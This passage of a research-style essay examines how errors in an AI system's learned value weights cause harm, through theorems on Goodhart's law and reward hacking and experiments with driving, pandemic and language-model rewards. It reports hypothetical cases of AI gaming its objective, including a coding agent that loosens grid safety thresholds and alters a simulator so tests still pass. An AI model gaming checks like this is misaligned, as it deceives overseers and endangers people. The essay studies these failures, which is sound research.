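This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights when they are drawn as arrows on graph paper. For the swapped weights, it is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 92%.

With *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of the money spent on a good adds the same amount of value. An extra pound adds *v* ÷ *x* to the score, so the system divides the budget in exact proportion to its learned weights. If each set of weights adds up to one, the true value falls short of the best by:

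*D* = *w*₁ ln(*w*₁ ÷ *v*₁) + *w*₂ ln(*w*₂ ÷ *v*₂)

Statisticians call this quantity, *D*, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, and use it to measure how far one set of proportions lies from another. The loss can be stated as a share of the budget, but a percentage of value would mean little, since logarithms have no natural zero. Spending a fraction *e* to the power −*D* of the budget with the right weights would do as well as spending all of it with the wrong ones. For the swapped weights, *D* is 0.081, so 92% of the budget would be enough.

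| Learned weights (nursing, outings) | Linear: value kept | Square root: value kept | Logarithmic: budget that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 67% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 100% | 84% | 31% |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 83% | 0% |

The last two columns use different units. Counted as budget, the square-root figures would be 85%, 70% and 69%, which doesn't change the pattern.

The same formula appears in Kelly betting, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. Someone who follows it at a racetrack divides all her money among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. If her estimates are off, her average logarithmic growth per race falls by the divergence between the true chances and her estimates. If she bets nothing on a horse that can win, she will eventually lose everything, which is the 0% case in the table.

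With either kind of diminishing returns, most of the value survives even a gross error such as swapping the weights. As the error shrinks, the loss shrinks much faster. With logarithmic returns, learned weights of 0.55 and 0.45 waste about 0.5% of the budget, and equal weights, which are twice as wrong, waste about 2%. So a developer who gets every weight roughly right loses little value from the remaining error, provided the system also has the right shape of returns.

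A near-zero weight is another matter, and there the two kinds of diminishing returns give very different answers. Both make the first few pounds spent on outings very valuable. But under square-root returns Ruth can still have a decent life with no outings at all, while under logarithmic returns no amount of nursing makes up for having none. For outings the square root seems closer to the truth. Replace outings with food, and the logarithm does. A weight near zero is ruinous only where at least a little of the good is indispensable. (Adding logarithms ranks outcomes as multiplying the goods together would, and whether human value works like that is a dispute of its own.)

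Even then, the loss grows gradually as the weight of outings shrinks. Each tenfold cut in that weight does as much harm as cutting the budget to about 40% of its previous size. With a weight of 0.001, Ruth is still as well off as she would be with perfect weights and 12% of the budget. With a weight of one in a million, the equivalent is 0.8% of the budget. A system that wasted 69% of the money but made the family four times richer would leave her better off than perfect weights and the old budget. If the weight is exactly zero, however, no increase in wealth helps.

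### Why rough weights often do

Psychologists found decades ago that moderate errors in a model's weights can do little harm to its predictions. A linear model might predict a student's graduate grades from a weighted sum of a few test scores. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes called such a model "proper" if its weights give the best possible predictions and "improper" if they don't. Earlier research had found that proper models beat the intuition of clinicians. Dawes presented evidence that improper models beat it too, and that weighting every predictor equally works well.

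One of his examples predicts whether a couple is happy from two numbers, how often they have sex and how often they argue. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) gives the figures. All 12 unhappy couples in a colleague's data argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. Nobody had estimated how many arguments having sex once makes up for. The samples are tiny, but later small studies reached the same conclusion.

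Equal weights can predict about as well as weights fitted to data. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who summarizes Dawes as finding that an equally weighted formula will probably be as accurate on new cases as the regression that was optimal in the original sample. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, which don't recur in new cases.

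The decision researchers Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards described the general phenomenon as a *flat maximum*. On a plot of a model's performance against its weights, the best weights sit on top of a broad, nearly level hill, so small changes to them hardly lower performance. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that this "curse of insensitivity" is a convenience, because it lets people choose the model that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. Statisticians had regarded it as a nuisance because it stops them from telling good models apart.

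Predicting differs from choosing what to value, but the result carries over to some choices. Dawes discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry, a question that depends on competing aims as well as facts. If human values behave like his predictors, an AI system with crude weights should make mostly sound decisions, and engineers would do better to check that no important value is missing than to refine the weights.

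### Scoring familiar options and searching for extreme ones

The flat maximum depends on which options the weights are used to rank. Suppose each option in a large set has some amount of two goods, and both goods vary equally across the set. We can score every option with the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and again with wrong weights. The correlation between the two sets of scores measures how closely they agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

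| How the two goods occur together (correlation) | Agreement of equal weights with the true ones | Agreement of swapped weights with the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Usually together (0.5) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Independently (0) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| More of one nearly always means less of the other (−0.9) | 0.75 | 0.14 |

In ordinary data, good things often come together. Able students tend to do well on several tests, and a good care home tends to have both kind staff and clean rooms. Almost any sensible weights will then pick out the same winners. (With independent goods, the figure for swapped weights is the same 0.92 as under square-root returns, because the formula is the same cosine.)

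A hard search removes this protection because it eliminates the easy choices, on which everybody agreed. It leaves only options on the Pareto frontier, where more of one good always means less of the other, as with Ruth's four original arrangements. Swapped weights give these options scores that are almost unrelated to the true ones, even though the weights are no worse than before.

Searching for the option with the highest score also selects for error in the score. This kind of problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant model a measure as the true goal plus random noise. An option that scores very high probably has both a high true value and a large error in its favour. If value and error are independent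 and follow bell curves of equal width, about half of an exceptional score is error.

Losing half of the apparent gain would be disappointing but not disastrous, because the other half is real. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why thin-tailed distributions, such as the bell curve, allow this. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five, so a very high total most likely combines a fairly large amount of value with a fairly large amount of error. But if enormous errors are less rare than enormous values, harder selection eventually finds options that score extremely well and are no better than average. With a wrong weight, the error is not random but grows with the overweighted good, so the danger depends on whether a system can produce that good in amounts nobody has seen before.

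*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) observes that optimizing a system against a learned reward in effect changes the situations in which that reward has to be right. For example, if raters compared a walk with a companion to an afternoon in the garden, their answers give little information about how they would judge a life behind a locked door.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, works through similar conditions with a robot that can sit on a left-hand square, sit on a right-hand square or walk between them. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to its designers wanting it on the left and 49.9% to the right. Each turn on the correct square earns one point, so these probabilities act as weights with linear returns. The best plan is to go left and stay there for ever. Armstrong argues that this isn't a mistake, even though it looks one-sided.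 Walking back and forth wastes turns in the middle, so before anyone knew which square was more likely, an advocate of either would have agreed to the robot staying on whichever it turned out to be.

Armstrong then makes the returns diminish, so that each turn the robot spends on a square is worth slightly less than its previous turn there. The robot now keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as neither probability is zero. He thinks people fear one-sided optimization because they implicitly know that their own values have diminishing returns, while the objectives they write down are linear.

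This points to an error that correcting the weights would not fix. If the family's system has exactly the right weights, 0.6 and 0.4, but treats the returns as linear, it spends nothing on outings. If the true returns are logarithmic, the result is as bad as omitting outings from the objective. The reassuring figures for moderate errors in the weights all assumed that the system had the right model of how quickly the returns from each good diminish, which may be hard to learn from comparisons between ordinary options.

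### Almost any proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that there are practically no imperfect objectives that stay safe to optimize however hard the system searches. They call a learned objective, or *proxy*, "hackable" if it ranks some two policies (complete rules for how to act) in the opposite order from the true objective. If a proxy is unhackable, raising its score can never lower the true score.

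Some wrong weights pass this test when the choices are few. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. The robot counts all three equally. It can be indifferent between two options when the owner is not, but it never prefers the one the owner values less, because any two rooms together are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the kitchen were worth 3, the robot would still choose the attic and the bedroom over the kitchen alone, but the owner would prefer the kitchen.

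The problem becomes general once policies can involve chance. Suppose that the proxy and the true objective have the same best and worst plans but value a middling plan differently. By the true objective, the middling plan is as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best plan and a 30% chance of the worst. By the proxy, it is only as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of each. The true objective therefore ranks the middling plan above a lottery with a 60% chance of the best plan and a 40% chance of the worst, while the proxy ranks that lottery higher, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every plan would need to have the same equivalent lottery under both objectives, and then they would rank everything identically.

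Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that choose their actions, possibly at random, based only on their current situation. Over the full set of such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or ranks them all equally. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid this limit. But if the set of policies is finite, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

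The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. Changing a weight from 0.60 to 0.61 will usually make a proxy hackable, but the options it puts in the wrong order may be almost equally good. For example, the robot with equal weights has a hackable objective when the kitchen is worth 3, but if it has time for the whole house, it will clean all three rooms, which is also best for the owner. By contrast, if the owner values all three rooms equally and the robot ignores the kitchen, its objective counts as unhackable, but it may leave the kitchen dirty.

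The paper calls hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". It also notes that the definition counts harmless disagreements, such as a dish-washing robot's failure to notice a plan that would solve climate change. An earlier theorem about omitted components proves large losses, but under narrower assumptions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later proposed a test closer to what most people worry about. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only if optimizing a plausible proxy produces worse results by the true objective than some baseline behaviour, such as typical human driving.

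### When a means counts as an end

A small error can lead to a large loss even on that stricter test. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with a three-state world in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent starts in a common state, which earns no points, and on each step has a small chance ε of reaching a stepping stone, where it loses one point. From there it can move to the goal, which earns a large number of points, *M*, and sends it back to the start.

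With *M* = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 points minus the one-point penalty. This is about 0.97 points per step, the best any policy can do.

Suppose the agent has learned everything correctly except the stepping stone's reward, which it takes to be 5 instead of −1. Under the learned objective, a full round earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while standing still on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent stops there permanently. Under the true objective, it loses a point on every step, and no policy in this world could do worse.

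Any learned reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone, less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have created the trap. In the terms used for Ruth's budget, the agent is dividing up its time, and average reward is linear in time. The agent therefore spends all its time on whatever gives the most reward per step, and the goal yields little per step because it takes so long to reach again. If the hundredth consecutive step on the stepping stone were worth much less to the agent than the first, the trap would be far weaker.

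This error differs a little from the misweightings so far, because the agent gives a small positive weight to the stepping stone, which is a means and should have had no positive weight as an end in itself. Marklund and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces this error all the time. Their example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If an assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

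They model a rater who compares short clips of behaviour and, like Alice, considers where each clip is likely to lead. The standard method assumes that the rater judges only what happens in the clip. When each clip is a single step and comparisons are unlimited, the method learns a reward for each state equal to that state's whole future promise, plus a constant. In the three-state world, this causes the trap whenever ε is small and *M* is even slightly above 1. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes true reward and future promise.

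Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. An earlier study trained an agent on learned rewards that credited it for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that has learned to value those short successes might keep producing them forever, because a cured patient stops coming and brings it no more reward.

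The theorem shows that for any degree of confusion between means and ends, some version of the three-state world, with *M* large enough and ε small enough, makes the agent do as badly as possible. It doesn't show that every small confusion is ruinous in any given world. With *M* = 100 and ε = 1/100, for example, a learned reward of 0.9 for the stepping stone would have done no harm. The result also covers only this one example, and the researchers expect their formal definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. They identify two features that make a world dangerous: very rewarding states that an agent can't visit often, and promising but unrewarding states where it can linger. Many real projects have both. For example, a company might find it easier to keep announcing promising drug candidates than to bring one to market.

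### How much information a safe objective needs

A year later, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argue more generally that nearly any fixed objective that judges only outcomes will lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a serious blackout much more likely.

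An engineer who foresaw this trick could forbid it, but there may be too many tricks to foresee. In the formal model, this problem is a shortage of information. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a learned objective once, in advance. The agent then finds out exactly how the world works and chooses the policy that scores highest on that objective.

The paper defines a catastrophe as anything whose value falls below a chosen safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of acting in complete ignorance, as an untrained robot does when it falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues think of this as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The lower baseline is the value that results when a superb optimizer pursues an objective unrelated to human wishes. They take this to be close to zero and much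 lower than the first, because such an agent would rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognise. Most of the disasters they have in mind are therefore futures of little value, though the model also allows futures that are worse than nothing.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for *I*, the number of bits of information that the learned objective must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

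*I* ≥ *D* ÷ *p*

Here *D* is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, now in bits. If *T* is the safety threshold and *b* is the lower baseline plus an allowance for its variability, then:

*D* = *T* log₂(*T* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂[(1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *b*)]

This quantity grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to pick out. The other quantity, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable single outcome if it tried. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Marking an outcome as safe doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the objective has to mark about 1 ÷ *p* outcomes as safe before the agent is likely to be able to reach one.

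With a threshold of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte of data, but a rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, with terabytes needed for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured *D* or *p* for a real system.

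The theorem also needs two strong conditions: the true value of outcomes must be unrelated to which outcomes are possible, and the values of different outcomes must be statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. The researchers recognise that the second condition rules out generalization, so they also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and values are independent between groups. They argue that this wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes will tend to be possible or impossible together.

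But an AI system that has the right values in the wrong proportions fits neither version. In the family's budget, one number fixes the ranking of every possible split, so a single well-chosen comparison gives information about all of them. A system that already understood twenty values and how their returns diminish would need only twenty weights. At ten bits each, enough to set a weight to about one part in a thousand, that is 200 bits. The theorem is a much more serious problem if the system has yet to learn the values themselves, or if the right exchange rates vary so much between situations that the system has to learn them separately for each one.

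The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent incurs a penalty for straying from the ignorant baseline policy, and a single number sets how strongly it pursues its objective despite that penalty. As long as some of the ignorant policies are better than others, some combination of objective and optimization pressure does better than the baseline, however few bits the designer can supply. A very imperfect objective can therefore be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The proof shows only that such a level of pressure exists, and doesn't give a developer a way to tell when the system has passed it.

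All of this assumes an agent that maximises its objective outright. Developers usually stop training early and deploy the system with frozen parameters, at which point it isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

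## Experiments in which the weights were changed

Only experiments can show how often a wrong weight causes serious harm when a learning algorithm does the searching, and few exist. Pan and colleagues ran an early one and reported misweighting separately from other faults.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. In the traffic task, the agent steers a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, modelled on Austin, Texas, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules that have five levels. In the third task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. To increase optimization pressure, the researchers mainly used larger neural networks. The largest had between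 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
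| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Limited scope | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting in place of points | Wrong concept | No | No |

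As networks grew, the true reward fell with one of the four misweighted rewards and four of the five other faulty rewards. This fits the idea that wrong weights are milder than other errors, but with only nine cases, a split at least this favourable to misweighting would occur about one time in six even if the kind of fault made no difference.

The pandemic task allows a rough comparison of misweighting with omission. Giving health too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but leaving out political cost did. With political cost left out, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward fell, because strict rules are unpopular when people see few signs of illness. The two faults concern different components, so the result doesn't show what a low weight on political cost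 would have done.

Pan and colleagues don't give the weights, even in the appendix, where the relevant section contains only plots. A penalty that is "too small" could be a tenth of the right one or nine tenths, so the results can't show how the harm grew with the size of the error. They also don't describe what the larger networks did in the one misweighted case that went badly.

### Longer training and sudden drops

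Longer training on the *Riverraid* misweighting lowered the true reward, although the table lists this misweighting as harmless. The table mostly reflects network size, and a larger network doesn't always optimize its reward more strongly. The true reward favored staying alive and flying smoothly, and the faulty one penalized jerky flying too little. Both rewards rose at first, presumably because learning to crash less raises both. Later gains on the faulty reward probably came from jerky flying. If we count this result, two of the four misweightings did harm.

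The paper also contains a benchmark for detecting bad policies. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards. With misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 policies were labelled problematic on the merging road and 9 of 12 at a bottleneck, even though the true reward fell with network size in only one of these two cases.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden drop in the true reward a *phase transition*. It happens when the agent reaches a level of capability at which it switches to a different kind of behaviour, and the faulty reward rises as the true one falls. In their clearest example, the faulty reward uses the wrong concept, average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto a highway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. The more numerous cars on the highway then keep their speed, which raises the average,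 but the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

The same thing can happen with a wrong weight. Suppose Ruth's carer, who gives safety ten times its proper weight, at first thinks only of letting her walk alone. When he thinks of a companion, his score rises from 690 to 880 and the true value rises from 150 to 160. When he then thinks of the garden, his score rises to 940, but the true value drops to 130. Anyone extrapolating from the first change would have expected the true value to rise again.

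Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted, smaller network, but none was reliable on every fault. The best ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 81% of the time for one traffic misweighting and 89% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five faults in the benchmark.

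A faulty reward can also look reliable before training. In most of the cases that went wrong, the true and faulty rewards were positively correlated across runs, though the correlation was weaker after training than near the start. *Correlated Proxies* reports the same pattern in later tests that reuse three of the tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that such a correlation is measured only in situations that a reference behaviour reaches. Intensive optimization may lead to other situations.

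### How many crashes is an arrival worth?

Pan and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, whereas Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that other researchers had designed in earnest to train self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 publications and studied ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to work out how the reward weighed crashing against reaching the destination.

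The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total, because the reward for driving or the penalty for standing still outweighed the penalty for crashing.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the reward would accept. They looked for the probability *p* of a safe arrival at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

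value of parking = *p* × value of arriving + (1 − *p*) × value of crashing

For example, suppose that parking is worth 0, arriving after a 10-kilometre trip is worth 100, and crashing halfway is worth −900. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when *p* is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. Nine full trips and half of another make 95 kilometres, so this reward would favour driving over parking for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. Raising that threshold to 100,000 kilometres would require setting the value of a crash to about −1,000,000.

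A car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The designers had included collisions in the reward and presumably knew that collisions were bad, so this looks like misweighting on a huge scale. It isn't a pure case, though, because at least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded means to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as if they were ends. Knox and colleagues analysed the rewards themselves, so their figures don't measure how often the trained cars crashed.

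A low crash penalty can be practical because a heavy one may teach an agent that drives badly never to leave the parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In practice, all eight research groups that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then often train the final agent for longer. The *Riverraid* result shows that a reward can look fine after short training and fail later.

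Overlapping reward components can also distort the weights. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice, even if each penalty seems reasonable on its own. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers on autonomous driving were still paying too little attention to reward design.

### When the right weights make training worse

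Getting the weights right doesn't guarantee the best result as measured by those weights. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tested this on programs that classify images. In its main example, a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and missing a case is counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers chose that ratio as an illustration, but unequal weights are common in such training.

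The usual method builds the ratio into the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If *p* is the probability that the program gave to the correct answer and *w* is the weight of that answer, the loss is:

loss = −*w* × ln(*p*)

With two possible diagnoses and *w* = 99 for pneumonia, a program that estimates the chance of pneumonia as *q* minimizes its expected loss by reporting 99*q* ÷ (99*q* + 1 − *q*). It should report 92% when the real chance is 10%, 99% when it is 50%, and 99.9% when it is 90%. These exaggerated figures lead to suitably cautious diagnoses. But because the program reports close to 100% for nearly every doubtful X-ray, it gains little by learning to tell a 50% case from a 90% one.

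Autor and colleagues compared this with a program trained without weights to report *q* itself. They applied the 99-to-1 ratio to its reports only after training, using the same formula. Over five runs of each program, the one trained without weights had an average loss of 0.749 on new X-rays, compared with 0.805 for the one trained with them, even though both figures count missed pneumonia 99 times as heavily.

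The alternative method gave a lower weighted loss in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%. The comparisons covered other lung and heart conditions, a different weighting scheme and two sets of everyday images. The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a better probability changes a decision only when it falls on the other side of the decision threshold. Pneumonia diagnoses improved by 5.8% on the weighted measure, but two of the seven comparisons showed no difference to three decimal places.

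The weights still mattered, since a program trained without them and never adjusted afterward did significantly worse than one trained with them. The finding concerns when to apply the weights, and it may not carry over to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its developers normally have no list of probabilities to reweight. The paper has also not been peer reviewed.

A theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), gives a different reason to delay fixing the weights. Training a language model on one set of weights makes it perform worse when judged by any other set that favours different answers, so a developer who expects the right weights to vary between users loses flexibility by fixing them early. In that argument, the model does well by the weights it was trained on, but Autor and colleagues found that this is not always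 true.

### Reward weights in language models

In the closest language-model experiment, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to draw flowcharts of business processes from written descriptions. An automatic reward scored each chart from 0 to 1 on whether it followed the drawing rules, how readable it was and how faithfully it matched a reference chart. Most versions of the reward gave −1 for an invalid chart. They trained the models with the three qualities weighted equally, and also with each quality in turn weighted three times as heavily as the others.

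Suppose that equal weights are the right ones. Averaging the published scores over all 105 test descriptions, and counting −1 for each invalid chart, gives these results:

| Model | Trained on example charts first? | Equal weights, two runs | Rules × 3 | Readability × 3 | Faithfulness × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 0.73 and 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Llama | No | −0.34 and 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
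| Qwen | Yes | 0.73 and 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | No | 0.49 and 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The results only partly support Rombach and colleagues' conclusion that equal weights consistently do better. Equal weights did better for Llama after training on examples, but the other results are mixed, and without those examples both models did best with extra weight on faithfulness. The two equal-weight runs used mathematically identical rewards, written as separate programs, yet one pair ended at −0.34 and 0.42, so luck or a programming detail can evidently matter as much as a threefold change in a weight.

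Tripling the weight on the drawing rules made Llama worse at following them, with a rules score of 0.66 compared with 0.93 under equal weights. This is the oddest result, because an agent that simply maximised the lopsided reward would have sacrificed readability or faithfulness and had no reason to break more rules. As with the X-rays, the weights seem to have affected both what the model aimed for and how well it learned.

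Even so, reinforcement learning with a wrong weight was usually better than none. Before reinforcement learning, the models that had trained on examples scored −0.41 (Llama) and 0.31 (Qwen) by the same calculation. All six runs with lopsided weights that started from these models ended with higher scores, though one Llama run barely improved. Much of Llama's gain came from producing more valid charts, and with extra weight on the rules, its valid charts were on average slightly worse than before.

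Other researchers vary the weights to adjust a model's behaviour, without treating any one setting as correct. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a small Qwen model with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a sexually explicit request. With a weight of 0.5, it also declined to write explicit material but offered a milder romantic scene. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a similar experiment that varied the relative weights of helpfulness and harmlessness in a model with seven billion parameters. Such studies show that changing the weights can change a language model's behaviour, but they don't measure the damage caused by a wrong weight.

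None of these experiments repeats Pan and colleagues' test on language models of increasing size, so we don't know whether the one-in-four pattern holds for language models. The 2025 GPT-4o update doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI hasn't published the weights. The size of an error in the reward may also be a poor predictor of the harm it causes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors in a reward model do no harm in training and that others even help. In its experiments, a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers was sometimes only weakly related to the quality of the language model trained with it.

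### Chosen errors and small worlds

The share of misweightings that do harm also depends on which errors the experimenters test. Pan and colleagues picked four, so their figure of one in four cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce a harmful misweighting.

Whether a result counts as an error can depend on which goal researchers choose to treat as the true one. In the insulin task, the larger networks made the patient safer but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs about $1,350 and a unit of insulin about $0.32, so extra insulin pays for itself only if every 4,200 units or so prevent one visit. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true goal to be a low cost for a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator with health as the true goal and a reward that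 puts the cost of insulin first, so the safer treatment would have been a success by its standard.

The simulated worlds also limit how much harm an agent can do. The pandemic agent can only move between five levels of restriction, so it could never choose one that was far worse. On the other hand, the simulated agents trained on a fixed reward, whereas developers changed the driving rewards whenever they saw the agent behave badly.

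## Leaving out one value: the boredom example

Experiments in small simulated worlds cannot show what happens when a system that lacks one value controls the whole future. To think about that case, people mostly use the three imaginary minds in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, especially the one that never gets bored. That mind is harder to describe consistently than it first seems.

### Three minds with something missing

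The mind without boredom uses all the time and matter within its reach to replay one perfected experience. This failure comes from leaving out a value. The resulting future is bleak but not empty, because someone is there to have the experience, and a human being might be glad to have it once.

Yudkowsky calls the mind that wants only the feelings of discovery or love its own "experience machine", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He treats the fault as an omission, with one dimension of value missing, which fits a mind that knows the feeling of discovery isn't discovery and doesn't care. The fault could also be a wrong concept, if the mind mistakes the feeling for discovery itself. The mind would act the same way in either case, and the future is again bleak. It is also repetitive, because a false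 feeling of novelty satisfies this mind as well as a new experience would.

The last mind doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody enjoys its discoveries. The future it creates is empty, at least to those who think knowledge is worthless if no one is aware of it. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

Even a very intelligent mind might not correct a faulty objective, because it would judge any rewrite by its present objective. A mind without boredom would count a new taste for novelty as a loss, because it would then spend time on second-best experiences.

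If this mind really has all the other human values, though, it would presumably keep the future fairly varied without any separate taste for variety. It would value discovery, and nobody can discover the same thing twice. It would also value friendship, and a friendship that only repeats a single evening isn't much of a friendship. The endless replay requires the mind to count feelings of discovery as discoveries, or to wipe the memory of whoever has the experience before each repeat. Or perhaps novelty is part of so many values that removing it damages most of them, in which case the mind lacks much more than one value.

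### What a little boredom is worth

Boredom resembles diminishing returns on repeats of the same experience. If a planner scores each moment of a life separately and adds up the scores, the highest total always comes from repeating the best moment. The planner can avoid this only if a moment's score depends on what came before it.

Suppose a planner arranges 1,000 afternoons for Ruth. Her favourite afternoon is worth 10 the first time and 10% less with each repeat. There are also 1,000 other pleasant afternoons, each worth 6 the first time. The table compares a planner that uses the correct 10% loss per repeat with one that uses 1% and one that uses zero.

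| Loss per repeat, according to the planner | Times Ruth has her favourite afternoon | True value of the 1,000 afternoons | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 5 | 6,011 | 100% |
| 1% | 51 | 5,794 | 96% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Ruth loses 4% of the value if boredom has a tenth of its proper strength, but 98% if there is no boredom at all. So Yudkowsky's example is poor evidence about systems that merely give novelty too little weight.

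The 98% also depends on the assumption that repeats eventually become worthless. If a repeat of Ruth's favourite afternoon is always worth at least 5, the planner without boredom achieves 5,017, or 83% of the best possible.

### What counts as the same thing again

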